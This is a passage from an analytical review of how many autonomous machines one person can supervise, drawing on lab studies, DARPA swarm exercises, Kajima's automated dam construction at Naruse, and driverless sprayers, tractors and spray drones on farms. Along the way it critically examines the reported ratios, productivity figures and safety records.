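These results are preliminary. Only five participants were experienced operators, and only 19 of the 27 participants rated their confidence. The main statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, although each participant made four, so the differences look more certain than they are.

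It is also unclear how well the experts' patience would carry over to a fleet. A supervisor who gives machines time to resolve problems on their own intervenes less often. But if a truck is blocking a haul road, waiting also delays the machines behind it.

Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to request help. They would then have much less watching to do, but this would not have helped with the robot that re-explored an old tunnel, because nothing in its software would have triggered a request.

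### Displays and the pull of a single view

Someone driving a machine remotely can become absorbed in one view and stop checking the others, which researchers call cognitive tunnelling. Liu, Kim and Ham (2023), in *Multi-user immersive environment for excavator teleoperation in construction*, identify visual information as the main contributor to this and to mental overload. They describe a trade-off between a virtual reality headset, which gives the driver a first-person view with a sense of depth, and a bank of monitors, which shows the machine and its surroundings from several angles at once.

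The reviewed studies found mixed effects of virtual reality on operator errors. In one, people who operated a virtual excavator with a headset made fewer control errors than people who used a flat screen, because they could judge depth better. In another, people made more errors pressing buttons on a control panel in virtual reality.

Liu and colleagues built an excavator simulator for two people. The operator wears a headset and digs near buried pipes, while a spotter watches for hazards and warns the operator by speech or gesture. Operators reported a stronger sense of being on the site and better interaction with the spotter, compared with a system that used ordinary monitors. These ratings do not measure whether operators noticed more of their surroundings. The arrangement suggests that attentional tunnelling could be remedied by letting one person concentrate on the task while another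 watches the wider scene.

An overview display can have a similar effect with several robots. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for managing a team of mobile robots with controls that only let people drive them. People with only the driving controls often dealt with one robot at a time, while those with the overview tended to send the robots to different areas and so covered more ground.

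Overall workload was almost the same with the overview (2.4 on a five-point scale) as without it (2.5). People with the overview reported less frustration but more mental demand (3.1 against 2.5). Scores varied so much from person to person that chance may explain these differences.

Switching from an overview to a single machine creates another problem, which *FleetScape* describes in drone control. If the camera view and the map face different ways, the operator has to rotate one of them mentally and then work out which way to push the controls. A supervisor who takes over a truck that is reversing towards the camera would have the same problem, probably under time pressure.

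Very few of these studies involved people who work on building sites. An exception is *Teleoperation Interfaces for Compact Demolition Robots* (Rodrigues, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten construction workers tried a standard interface for remote demolition machines and another with additional sensory feedback. The pilot study was meant to improve the new interface and cannot show how many machines a worker could manage.

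### One order for a hundred robots

The largest fleets in the research literature were used in military field exercises in which a person commanded robots in groups. In its OFFSET programme, the US defence research agency DARPA tested swarms of ground robots and drones at army training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker report on the final exercise in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) and conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on realistic missions.

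In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that the commander launched a mission plan prepared in advance and then added "plays", which Adams compares to a quarterback's in American football. Each play gave a task to many vehicles at once. The commander picked a play in a virtual reality interface, adjusted it to the situation and sent it out, but did not drive any of the vehicles. Otherwise, the commander monitored the swarm, including vehicles that lost contact among the buildings.

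The robots also did much of their routine work automatically. A typical drone battery lasted about 20 minutes, while the programme aimed at missions of three hours or more. If 100 drones flew continuously, one would need a fresh battery every 12 seconds, too often for any commander to manage by hand. Under software developed for the project, a drone with a low battery signalled for a replacement and flew back without the commander having to be involved, though somebody on the ground still had to change the battery.

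Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors and asked for a rating every ten minutes. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload. Adams describes overloads of three to five minutes, typically in stressful conditions such as a day of 29-mile-an-hour winds. Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that during one part of a mission, the longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and 95 per cent of the estimates were in the normal range.

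The commander's workload rose while preparing a play and dropped once the play was sent. Launching the mission plan had no visible effect on workload, because the planning was already done. Commanding robots in groups therefore saves effort during the mission partly by moving that effort to the preparation.

They also leave the commander knowing less about each robot. The interface deliberately hid detail and used icons to show which vehicles had problems. Hunt and colleagues note that summary displays can reduce workload, but that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control* (2019) summarises earlier work in which operators performed better when they could direct both the overall task and single robots. A contractor would probably need both too. An order to "compact this layer" can go to several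 rollers, but the supervisor has to know which one has stopped, and where, before a mechanic goes in.

The exercises were impressive as engineering, but they are weak evidence about people in general, because the commander was trained and belonged to the team that developed the system. Finishing a mission while overloaded also does not show how much the commander missed. A swarm can often complete its mission even if some drones drop out, so lapses are less serious than they would be with a bulldozer.

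Fleet sizes also need careful reading, because some are plans or goals. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team planned for at least 250 vehicles but ended up with 183 (44 ground robots and 139 drones). The launch area was so cramped that the team had to study how to launch more vehicles without congestion. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the system of another team in the programme, which aimed to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

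### Splitting the work between two people

The OFFSET exercises kept one person in command and gave the robots more to do. Another way to supervise more robots is to add a second person with a different job.

Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied how to decide which of two people should handle a robot's fault. The robot collected medicines from shelves, as a nursing assistant might. One operator was in the room with it and the other worked remotely through a screen. Both solved Sudoku puzzles as their main task and paused when the robot assigned them a fault, such as a failed grasp or an object too large for its gripper.

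The system gives each fault to the person with the higher score:

score = ability × (expected benefit − share of repair time so far)

Ability is how well the person's estimated skills meet the demands of the fault. The benefit depends on how urgent the fault is and how quickly the person has dealt with earlier ones:

expected benefit = urgency × (1 + speed) / (1 + urgency)

A person's speed is 1 minus the ratio of their average repair time to a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 100 seconds, the local operator averages 30 seconds and the remote one 65. Their speeds are 0.7 and 0.35. For a fault with an urgency of 1 that both can handle fully, the benefits are 0.85 and 0.675. If the two have spent equal time on repairs, the scores are 0.35 and 0.175, so the local operator gets the job. If the local operator has already done 60 per cent of the repair work, the scores are 0.25 and 0.275, so the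 remote operator gets the job despite being slower.

Genua and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of people, after using 20 minutes of practice faults to estimate each person's ability. The robot waited an average of 258 seconds per trial for faults to be resolved, compared with 313 seconds under random assignment. The share of faults resolved within the time limit rose from 69 to 85 per cent, and the difference between the two people's repair times fell from 132 to 34 seconds. Their rate of solving Sudokus did not change.

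Random assignment is a weak baseline, and sending every bulky object to the person in the room might have achieved some of the same gain. Remote operators still missed the time limit for 45 per cent of the faults assigned to them. On a construction site, choosing the local person may also mean stopping all the unmanned machines before anyone walks in, and the score does not include that downtime.

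Two people who share a fleet also each need to know what the other is doing. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight pairs of operators worked side by side with a shared display, apart with a shared display, or side by side with separate displays. Sitting together helped people regulate their workload, while the shared display helped each keep track of the other. A control room can provide both, but a supervisor at home and a mechanic at the field's edge would have only the shared display.

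*HELP*, the system in which two people supervised 12 robots, assigns one person in advance as floor operator and the other as remote driver. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built it to improve how robots handle objects by letting them practise and having people correct their mistakes. The floor operator watches the robots and carries a small keyboard that can stop any of them for a takeover. The system then sends that robot's camera feed to the remote driver's headset, and the robot waits until the connection is ready. Software trained on the floor operator's past decisions can also request a takeover.

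Splitting the work between a remote driver and a floor operator saves training as well as time. A remote driver may need weeks or months to learn to handle the robots smoothly, and the developers did not want someone with that skill to spend time walking between machines and tidying up. The floor operator does not need that skill, and learns from long observation to recognize when a robot is about to fail.

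This also means that the floor operator understands the situation, but the remote driver takes the controls. The driver usually joins when a robot is already in trouble, and has to rely on the camera view and what the floor operator passes on. If two robots need driving at once, one has to wait.

After this training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of attempts at four tasks and completed them at 1.7 to 4.2 times the previous rate. These gains come from better-trained robots and do not show whether two people with the same mixed duties could have supervised the 12 robots equally well, or how tired the two specialists were by the end of the day.

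### Why the numbers do not compare

The studies give limits or fleet sizes from five to over 100, but the people in them were doing different jobs.

| Study | Robots and people | What the people did | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | 3 to 9 simulated cars, one person | Watched, and handed stuck cars to an imaginary colleague | 15 minutes per fleet size |
| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 simulated drones, one person | Identified the colour of a missing drone | 7 seconds per clip |
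| Jiang and colleagues | 1 simulated robot, one person | Decided when to help, then set a waypoint | One intervention per tunnel system |
| Genua and colleagues | 1 real robot, two people | Fixed assigned faults between puzzles | About 10 minutes per trial |
| *HELP* | 12 real robots, two people | One watched and reset robots, the other drove | Repeated rounds of robot training |
| Adams and colleagues | About 100 real robots, one commander and a ground crew | Sent orders to groups and monitored the swarm | Long missions over about 10 days |

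Even the meaning of failure differs between rows. The Coventry participants failed if they overlooked a stuck car. In HELP, the floor operator deliberately sets up situations in which robots often fail, because the corrections make good training data, whereas a contractor wants as few of those situations as possible.

The reported number of people is just as unreliable. The Coventry study doesn't count the colleague who would take over the stuck cars, and the figure of one commander for 100 robots excludes everyone who changed batteries. A site that copied either ratio without adding those people would soon have machines standing idle.

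For someone planning a site, the Coventry result is probably the most useful of these because it at least measures how well people watch. Five to seven machines is a reasonable starting point for someone who only watches and has a colleague ready to take over, but it is likely too many for someone who must also drive them, at least if the machines often need help. The evidence comes from 15-minute trials with simulated cars that did not depend on one another.

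A convincing test for earthmoving would put experienced machine operators in charge of a linked fleet for full shifts, vary the size of the fleet, and measure the output and the number of problems the operators overlooked. It would also need a few faults that raise no alarm, as when the robot kept exploring an old tunnel. The three controllers at Naruse had just under five machines each, which happens to match the Coventry figure. But they had a scheduler, a closed zone and two colleagues in the room, and nobody has tested how much each of these added to their capacity.

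## Construction sites where a few people run many machines

Naruse Dam, where three controllers ran 14 machines from a distant room, is probably the best documented site of this kind. The dam is in the mountains of Akita in northern Japan, and its design is 114.5 metres high with a crest 755 metres long. Kajima and two partners build it from cemented sand and gravel, which machines lay in flat layers, much as in an embankment. Asai (浅井, 2023), an engineer at one of the partners, writes in *成瀬ダム堤体打設工事 現場見学会* that deep snow limits the work to about six months a year. This gives the builders a strong reason to work day and night during the season.

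Kajima calls its system A4CSEL (pronounced "quad accel"). It first used the system at another dam in 2015 and introduced it at full scale at Naruse in 2020. Kajima creates the fleet by fitting ordinary 55-tonne dump trucks, 21-tonne bulldozers and 11-tonne rollers with satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a control computer.

### From a day's plan to a moving machine

Izushi and Hamamoto explain how Kajima's engineers run the dam site like a factory. The engineers break the work into single movements, then combine these into standard sequences that machines can repeat, such as the cycle of hauling, spreading and rolling. Factories already have software that can put hundreds of such jobs in order.

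To plan a shift, someone enters the area to fill, the number of machines and the thickness of the layer. The software then has to assign each task a machine and a start time. A roller cannot start on a strip until the bulldozer has spread it, and two machines cannot use the same ground at once. The software cannot try every order, because even 15 tasks can be ordered in 1.3 trillion ways, and a 12-hour shift can have 1,500 tasks.

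Kajima's scheduler uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding. The algorithm starts with a batch of possible schedules and scores each one on working time, cost and safety. It keeps the better schedules, combines parts of them, makes some random changes and scores the results again. After many rounds it usually has a good schedule, though not necessarily the best one. Even with 1,500 tasks, this takes around ten minutes. A simulation then checks that the machines can carry out the plan.

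The plan contains about two tasks for every minute of the shift, so people cannot approve each one. A control system releases each task when the order of work and the available space allow it. Another program turns the task into a route and sends it to the machine. The machines adjust for small problems themselves, such as uneven ground or a load that a truck has tipped slightly off target.

The control system detects larger deviations by comparing the machines' data with the plan. Suppose a bulldozer should have finished a strip at 10:40 but is still spreading at 10:50. The roller behind it cannot start, so the system registers the delay and can adjust the work that follows. It also checks the shape and quality of the finished layer. Izushi and Hamamoto say that this monitoring works because automated machines take much the same time each time they repeat a task. Human drivers' times vary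 so much that a ten-minute delay might be normal.

The trucks need the most coordination, because they share routes. Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025) describes how the software directs each truck to whichever of three conveyor lines will be ready to load it first. The truck then reverses for up to 600 metres to the tipping point, so it doesn't have to turn round. On straight stretches, the software predicts the trucks' positions to keep them apart. Where routes cross, it lets trucks through one at a time or one direction at a time. This prevents collisions, but a truck that breaks down in a crossing presumably holds up every truck that needs to pass.

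### What the controllers do

The controllers, whom Kajima calls IT pilots, set the day's work, allocate the machines and follow progress on their screens. In fiscal 2023 they began working from Kajima's test site in Odawara, near Tokyo, instead of from a room beside the dam. Izushi and Hamamoto report that the job still required the same number of people. With the move, nobody had to be posted to the mountains, and one room could serve several sites.

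The figure of just under five machines each is correct only if all three controllers were on duty together. They worked day and night shifts, and Izushi and Hamamoto do not say how many were on duty at once, so the true number of machines per controller could be higher. The Naruse Dam Construction Project's *A4CSEL* mentions plans for 20 to 30 automated machines at the dam, but this is not evidence that three people could supervise that many.

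For trucks alone, Kajima reports that one controller ran up to seven over periods totalling three and a half months. This total is far longer than any laboratory trial, and the trucks were real and depended on one another.

Kajima has not published how often the machines need help, which is the figure that matters most in the fan-out and queueing models. If one task in 100 needed a person, a plan of 1,500 tasks would produce 15 calls in 12 hours, or one every 48 minutes. If one in 20 did, a call would come about every ten minutes. With the same number of machines, three controllers could have an easy shift at the first rate and a busy one at the second.

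Asai reports that the automated fleet once worked for 28 hours and 20 minutes without a break. No one can watch for that long, so someone must have handed the running fleet over to a colleague. The colleague has to learn the state of every machine at once, which is harder than returning to a single neglected robot.

### The people outside the count

Kajima says that one controller replaced a hauling crew of 11, but this comparison overstates the benefit of the driverless trucks. In the conventional method, drivers take the trucks all the way to the plant, whereas at Naruse a conveyor carries the material about 800 metres from the plant to the dam. The conveyor would have shortened the trip for human drivers too, so it accounts for some of the ten-person reduction.

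The ratio excludes other people working at the dam. Asai found several staff permanently stationed in the plant's control room, and drivers operating excavators and wheel loaders in separate areas. The developers were still adjusting the machines' paths every day by trial and error. During the visit in August 2023, even the dump trucks had drivers because of where the work was taking place. Tablets in the cabs showed the drivers where to load and tip.

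The automated machines covered at most 97 per cent of a layer's area. Some of the rest had poor satellite reception, and some lay along the edges, where the formwork is in the way and an excavator with a vibrating attachment has to compact the material. The edges probably take far more labour per square metre than the open middle, so the machines' share of the work is likely smaller than their share of the area.

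The builders also changed other jobs to suit the fleet. A mobile crane on top of the dam would normally move the forms for the concrete faces, but it would get in the trucks' way. At Naruse, one worker instead runs a system that lifts the forms and slides them into place automatically. The driverless machines would not achieve the same result if the crane were still there.

Until then, the controllers had been Kajima employees who helped develop the system. They knew its weaknesses far better than an ordinary customer would, much like the commander of 100 robots in the OFFSET exercises.

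In 2023, Kajima used an earthworks site in northern Sendai to test whether outsiders could do the job. After a short training course, one employee of the earthmoving contractor controlled six machines from Odawara. Only a bulldozer and a roller were driverless. The other four were dump trucks with human drivers, which brought soil for the bulldozer to spread.

This person had to coordinate all six machines, since the trucks must arrive when the bulldozer has room for their loads. But six is a much weaker measure of how much they had to supervise, because a truck driver can notice a soft edge or a person on the haul road without help from Odawara. Sendai is still useful evidence that someone outside the development team could run the system on a smaller site, over public communication lines.

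### Three trucks in Florida, three rollers in Puerto Rico

At a housing development in Naples, Florida, one operator runs three dump trucks from a command centre 40 miles away. Equipment World's *World's First Operator to Run Multiple Driverless Dump Trucks at Once* describes how Teleo, a company that retrofits heavy equipment, set this up for a contractor who could not find enough drivers. The trucks drive themselves between the loading and dumping points. The operator takes over to pull up beside the excavator and dump the load, and switches between trucks by pressing a button.

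Controllers at Naruse step in when something goes wrong, but the operator in Florida takes over at least twice on every trip even when nothing does. Suppose a trip takes 12 minutes and the operator drives for 3 of them. Three trucks then need 9 minutes of driving in every 12, so the operator is busy 75 per cent of the time. A fourth truck would take up the rest. Better software for the open haul road would hardly help, because the limit comes from loading and dumping.

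If no colleague could watch the other trucks, the takeover rule proposed by the Japanese labour ministry's panel would cut output here by a third. Without the rule, three well-spaced trucks deliver 15 loads an hour. With it, each round of three loads takes 9 minutes of automatic travel and 9 minutes of driving while the other trucks stand still, so output falls to 10 loads an hour. Two trucks with their own drivers could match that. The arrangement would make sense only if the operator cost very little or drivers were very scarce.

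The rollers in Puerto Rico are an easier case. Ferrovial, the contractor, announced in September 2026 that one operator was supervising three of them on a new runway, 3,350 metres long and 46 metres wide, at the airport in Aguadilla. The rollers make repeated passes along planned paths within a defined area and stop automatically when they detect people or vehicles. One roller seldom has to wait for another, so a fault in one need not stop the other two, but all three depend on whoever delivers and spreads the material. Ferrovial says the system reduces downtime but gives no figures.

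| Site | Machines per person | The person's part | Work outside the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naruse, whole fleet | Just under 5, if all three controllers are on duty | Plans, watches and steps in | Plant, edges of the layer, adjusting the paths |
| Naruse, trucks only | Up to 7 | Watches and steps in | Conveyor and plant |
| Sendai | 6, of which 2 are driverless | Watches and coordinates | Driving the other four machines |
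| Naples, Florida | 3 | Drives each truck at both ends of its trip | Running the excavator |
| Aguadilla, Puerto Rico | 3 | Watches rollers on planned paths | Delivering and spreading the material |

These cases are good evidence that one person can run three to seven machines where the work repeats and a boundary keeps people out, but they do not support the same ratio on a crowded site where pipe layers, surveyors and delivery drivers come and go all day. The machines would have to stop each time someone came in, and someone would have to check the ground before they moved again.

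### Trials and the number of projects

JTC and Kajima are running a pilot to test whether the method also works in Singapore. Staff remotely monitor machines that work within virtual boundaries. According to AsiaOne, the target is 50 per cent fewer skilled operators. For the same number of machines, that is about two per operator, well below the ratios at Naruse. This may be a more realistic figure for a company starting out, but it counts only skilled operators and leaves out any extra technicians.

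The trial is at an early stage. Kajima is testing autonomous excavators and fleet coordination, according to JTC's *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation*. JTC is also writing operating guidelines with the manpower ministry, and Kajima plans to train local operators and record the lessons for other companies. If the tests succeed, the machines could start work on real projects in 2028 at the earliest, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *裕廊集团首测无人重型建筑机械* (2026). JTC expects at least 800 hectares of earthworks over the next five years, which would give it many places to use them.

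Japan has moved further, though the numbers are still small. The transport ministry (MLIT)'s *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026) counts 9 autonomous and 41 remotely operated projects in fiscal 2025, up from 4 and 21 the year before. Most of these projects therefore still need people to drive the machines. The figures cover only works that the ministry runs itself, and they count projects rather than machines or people, so they cannot show whether the number of machines per person is rising.

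Regional contractors have started to combine remotely operated and automated machines. On a beach-nourishment job in Komatsu, on Japan's west coast, a local firm loaded material with a remotely operated excavator, and an automated tracked carrier then hauled and tipped it. The carrier needs no driver, but it cannot leave until the excavator's operator has filled it.

Large contractors other than Kajima have similar systems. T-iCraft's developers report fully unmanned loading, hauling and spreading on a real project, in a clearly separated area, in an award application published by Japan's construction machinery association (JCMA, 2026). The system can also coordinate machines built by other companies. At Shin-Maruyama Dam, a group led by the contractor Obayashi ran a trial in which several machines worked together from an automatically generated plan. The machines ran without stops or delays,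 according to the transport ministry's award citation, which does not compare the trial with a normal shift.

Dams come up often because they suit trials. The transport ministry's *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a collection of examples from dam sites, explains that at large dams the same tasks repeat many times and the work yards are vast. Street repairs have neither advantage, so further success at dams would be weak evidence of how many machines one person could supervise on a street.

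### Productivity and accident figures

The builders of the Naruse dam set a Japanese record in May 2023 by placing 281,000 cubic metres of material in one month. The automated machines clearly did not prevent fast work on a very large site. But a monthly total also depends on the capacity of the plant, the width of the dam and the weather. None of these accounts compares the fleet with a crew of drivers doing the same work in the same conditions.

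Such a comparison matters because better coordination can save labour even when every machine has a driver. MLIT reports that on a paving job in western Japan, the contractor shared the live positions of the dump trucks with the site and the asphalt plant. The number of people coordinating deliveries fell from two to one, and their phone calls to drivers fell from ten a day to none. Kajima's scheduler may have brought some of the same benefit at Naruse, where it could direct human truck drivers through a tablet. Nobody has measured the gains from better scheduling and from removing the driver separately.

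The safety record has a similar problem. Izushi and Hamamoto, who work for Kajima, report no accidents at Naruse from the full introduction of automated work in 2020 until they wrote in mid-2024. They do not define "accident" or say how many hours the machines worked, and no one has independently checked the record.

Even if the record is completely accurate, it may cover too little work to show that the machines are safer. As a rough guess, 14 machines working 20 hours a day, 25 days a month and six months a year would reach 168,000 machine-hours in four seasons. Suppose that ordinary machines with drivers have one serious accident every 200,000 hours. A driverless fleet that was no safer would then have a 43 per cent chance of getting through those four seasons without one:

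e^(−168,000/200,000) = 0.43

With no accidents in 168,000 hours, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/168,000, or one in 56,000 hours. That limit is still more than three times the rate assumed for ordinary machines.

The record also provides very little evidence of how well the controllers supervise. If the barriers keep everybody away from the bulldozers, nobody gets hurt even when the person at the screen isn't paying attention. Readers could judge the supervision only if a contractor published the faults that controllers missed and how long they took to notice the others.

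Companies that sell these systems publish larger numbers. Equipment World's *Bluelight Expands Retrofit Autonomy to Volvo Articulated Trucks, Cat Rollers* reports that rollers fitted with Bluelight's technology have logged over 300,000 object detections and 60,000 automatic safety stops on highways, solar farms and housing developments. The company claims zero injuries over a billion square feet of work. These sites are closer to ordinary construction than a dam is, but the figures come from the seller, which measures the work by area instead of working hours.

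The stops are more informative than the zero. If both totals cover the same work, a roller stopped about once every 1,500 square metres. Some stops were for traffic cones and grade stakes, which endanger no one but interrupt the work. Others were for people and trucks that had come close to a moving roller. Bluelight's figures do not include the number of times the rollers should have stopped and did not, which would be much more informative about their safety.

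## Farms where one person watches a fleet

One person on a farm often watches more machines than a controller at Naruse does, but the machines seldom wait for each other. The number of machines one person can watch depends more on how soon somebody notices an alert and how long it takes to reach a machine that cannot free itself. Most of the figures come from the companies that make or use the machines.

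### Eight sprayers and a pickup

The Global Unmanned Spray System (GUSS) is a driverless orchard sprayer from California. Crinklaw Farm Services, a spraying business that was short of workers, developed it and put ten to work in 2018, according to Robotics and Automation News (2021). The operator sits in a pickup and monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop. The screen shows each machine's position, speed and spray rate, and a fault sets off a visual and an audible alert. GUSS still advertises the limit of eight, and Cummins, which makes the engine, puts it at ten, but both numbers are sellers' claims.

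The sprayer stops when its laser scanner detects something within 15 feet ahead. It can pass a pole at the side of a row, but waits for the supervisor if the pole is in the middle. Gary Thompson of GUSS explains in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Global Unmanned Spray System* that the supervisor drives over, steers the machine around the pole by remote control and presses Resume. This takes at most a minute if the supervisor is already at the pole, but might take five if they are across the field. A supervisor who knows where the poles are can get there before the sprayer does.

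Thompson says such stops happen at most three times a day, but doesn't say whether that is per sprayer or per fleet. Even if each of eight sprayers stopped three times a day, at five minutes per stop, the total would be only two hours.

Refills probably come far more often. Suppose the rows are 20 feet apart and the trees need 100 gallons an acre. At 2 miles an hour, a sprayer would empty its 600-gallon tank in about 75 minutes, so a fleet of eight would need a refill roughly every nine minutes. Nurse trucks bring the spray when a machine signals for it. If two sprayers run dry together and there is only one truck, one sprayer has to wait. The ratio of eight to one doesn't count the truck's driver.

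A supervisor who approaches a sprayer wears a vest that makes the machine pause when the supervisor comes within 30 feet. Hampton says in *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors* that everyone else stays out of the orchard because of the chemicals. During spraying, the orchard is therefore much like the closed zone of a dam site, and the work fits California's policy of allowing driverless machines where no field workers are present.

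### Five tractors, day and night

U.S. Sugar runs five driverless John Deere tractors in South Florida, up to 24 hours a day, to prepare land and cultivate sugarcane. One operator at a central station oversees them through fleet software from Autonomous Solutions, Inc., according to U.S. Sugar's *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar* (2026). U.S. Sugar plans to take a decade to extend the technology across 255,000 acres, so the title of *Autonomous Fleet of Tractors Works 255,000 Acres of Sugarcane Fields 24/7* (2026) is misleading.

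If the tractors run day and night, staffing one seat at the station for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Putting a driver in each of five tractors would take 21. The saving is still large, but a farm that budgeted for one operator would have nobody at the screen for three-quarters of the week.

The announcement does not include the rate of stoppages or interventions. It also omits what a tractor does when it meets an obstacle or loses its link, what the operator's screen shows, and who goes out to a tractor that stops at night. U.S. Sugar presumably knows all this after an 18-month pilot, but has not published it. For now, the case shows that a large grower considers the arrangement worth expanding, but not how much work the supervisor has.

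### A remote operator for several farms

Sabanto, which fits ordinary tractors with self-driving kits, found that farmers supervised their own machines poorly. Its founder, Craig Rupp, writes in *The First Virtual Field Operator (vFO)* that farmers spent their days dealing with one crisis after another and missed calls, texts and notifications. In early summer 2024, the company created a job for someone to watch the tractors for them.

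A farmer supervising one tractor can have a very low utilisation, meaning that the tractor takes up little of their time, and still leave it standing for an hour because they haven't noticed that it has stopped. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment similarly failed to notice drones that were waiting for them.

The farmer parks the tractor in the field with a full tank and texts the day's plan. The remote operator, in an office in Ames, Iowa, sets up the routes, starts the tractors, monitors them and moves them between fields. Sabanto's *Employee Spotlight* reports that the first person in the job, who had worked in benefits administration for nearly 20 years, could run 11 tractors at once. Rupp put the number at about 12, spread over five farms, in The Western Producer's *Sabanto adds more compatible models* (2024).

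These figures are not comparable with the five to seven cars that people watched best in the Coventry experiment. Rupp says the tractors do not need constant watching, only someone to answer their messages. According to Sabanto, sensors on the front of the tractor detect obstacles, and the operator can follow video from it. This arrangement depends on the tractor detecting when it needs help.

If the wheels get stuck in a wet spot, the tractor pauses and the remote staff mark the place for it to avoid, according to a job advertisement described in Fleet Maintenance's *Autonomous tractors usher in new operators, technicians* (2024). Marking the place may prevent a repeat, but the farmer still has to pull the tractor out, which Rupp expects to happen rarely.

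It may also be slow, because one attraction of the service is that farmers can go home in the evening. A tractor that gets stuck at midnight and waits until six loses as much time as 72 five-minute stops. With a remote operator, somebody notices the problem sooner, but the drive to the field takes just as long.

### Three drones under one pilot

Spray drones are the best documented of these fleets because US operators of heavy drones need permission, and the conditions attached to it are published. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) counts 1,082 operators of unmanned spray aircraft in the United States and 1,560 operators of crewed ones.

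Drones over 55 pounds usually required a pilot and an observer for each aircraft, the head of the manufacturer Hylio told Agri-Pulse, so three drones needed six people. In early 2024, the *Grant of Exemption* (2024) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed Hylio to fly three with one pilot and no observer, even at night. The FAA had allowed another company five drones per pilot, but it set a lower limit for Hylio because Hylio wanted to fly several drones at once, at night and without an observer. The published decision gives no calculation for either limit, though the FAA also relied on confidential documents from Hylio.

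The conditions reduce how much the pilot has to do at once. The drones fly automatically over land with controlled access, and the autopilot keeps them apart. The pilot must keep them in sight and have a backup remote control for each one. The ground station's screen identifies every drone, and at night the colours of their lights match those on the screen. The FAA expected the pilot to fly by hand only in an abnormal event, such as a motor failure.

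A drone that loses its link must follow a preset route to regain it, or land. Hylio's drones return at different heights (20, 30 and 40 feet), so they should stay apart even if a shared radio fault makes all three return at once.

A pilot working without an observer is not allowed to leave the ground station to refill a drone while another is in the air. Hylio reported 15,000 flights in 3,000 hours, an average of 12 minutes each. If refilling a drone and changing its battery takes 3 minutes, a pilot working alone with three drones flies them all for 12 minutes and then services them for 9. With a helper to service them, the drones can land in turn, and each is on the ground for only 3 minutes.

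| Crew and drones | Length of cycle | Average number in the air |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one drone | 15 min | 0.8 |
| One person, three drones | 21 min | 1.7 |
| Pilot and loader, three drones | 15 min | 2.4 |

One person working alone can do roughly twice as much with three times as many drones. Adding a second person to load them raises output by another 40 per cent, which may be worth the extra wage in a short spraying season. According to Agri Marketing, one Nebraska farmer who had used a pilot, a spotter and a loader for a single drone told Fox News Digital that the exemption would let two people run three drones.

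In *Precedent-Setting Part 137 UAS Exemption Granted to Hylio* (2024), the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents pilots of crewed spray planes, questions whether one pilot can keep chemicals off bystanders while flying three drones at night. The FAA pointed to its knowledge and skill tests and to state pesticide licences. It did not answer the association's other objection, that users can switch off the obstacle avoidance system. This objection is fair, even though the association's members compete with drones.

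The exemptions issued since June 2026, whose conditions Rupprecht Law reproduces, keep the limit at three. They also allow limited flight beyond the pilot's sight, for example where trees block the view. The pilot then needs an observer who has no other duties and works with only one pilot at a time. A drone that loses its link must stop spraying and follow its preset route. Rupprecht describes a case in which a manufacturer's software update disabled the automatic shut-off and the drone sprayed all the way home.

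A general US rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Under the proposal, the FAA would judge flights with several drones case by case, according to Agri-Pulse, so the final rule may not settle how many drones one pilot can fly.

### Coverage, people and implements

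Makers of driverless farm machines describe their alerts in much more detail than what a machine does when it loses its data link. Yet farms often have poor mobile coverage. Intel describes a two-square-mile vineyard where a partner had to build a private wireless network before driverless tractors could work. Carbon Robotics, which makes another tractor kit, uses a satellite connection, according to SpaceWar. In Japanese field trials, Okamoto and Noguchi kept remote monitoring and control running while the connection switched between wireless networks, helped by software that predicted network quality.

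Under trees, a sprayer may have a poor satellite position signal even though its data link works, so GUSS adds other sensors. The supervisor needs to know whether positioning or the data link has failed. If positioning fails, the machine may report the wrong location. A machine that has lost its data link may still have an accurate position but be unable to send it.

Public paths make it harder to keep people away from the drones. The drone exemptions require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from uninvolved people who have no protective barrier. One walker halfway along the edge of a square 40-acre field would put about nine acres off limits to the drones. The pilot has to notice the walker while keeping track of three drones.

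Closing the field to people may not work where robots are meant to help seasonal crews. Hampton describes driverless carts that carry bins of produce for pickers, who must share the rows with them. A supervisor could not treat every person near a cart as an intruder, and a cart that stopped for every picker would do little work.

Stopping the wheels may not make a farm machine safe. According to Future Farming, Sabanto's system also controls the hitch, the hydraulics and the power take-off (the spinning shaft that drives many implements). The shaft or a falling implement could injure someone clearing a blockage even when the tractor is standing still. A remote stop therefore has to make the implement safe too, and the person in the field needs a way to confirm that it has.

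Implements can also fail without stopping the tractor. In CIOReview's example, a rock or stick caught in a tillage tool drags a growing mound of soil across the field. A driver would get down and pull it out, but a remote supervisor may see the tractor moving at the right speed along the right path and assume all is well, much like the people who overlooked the robot exploring an old tunnel.

### Stoppages and hours

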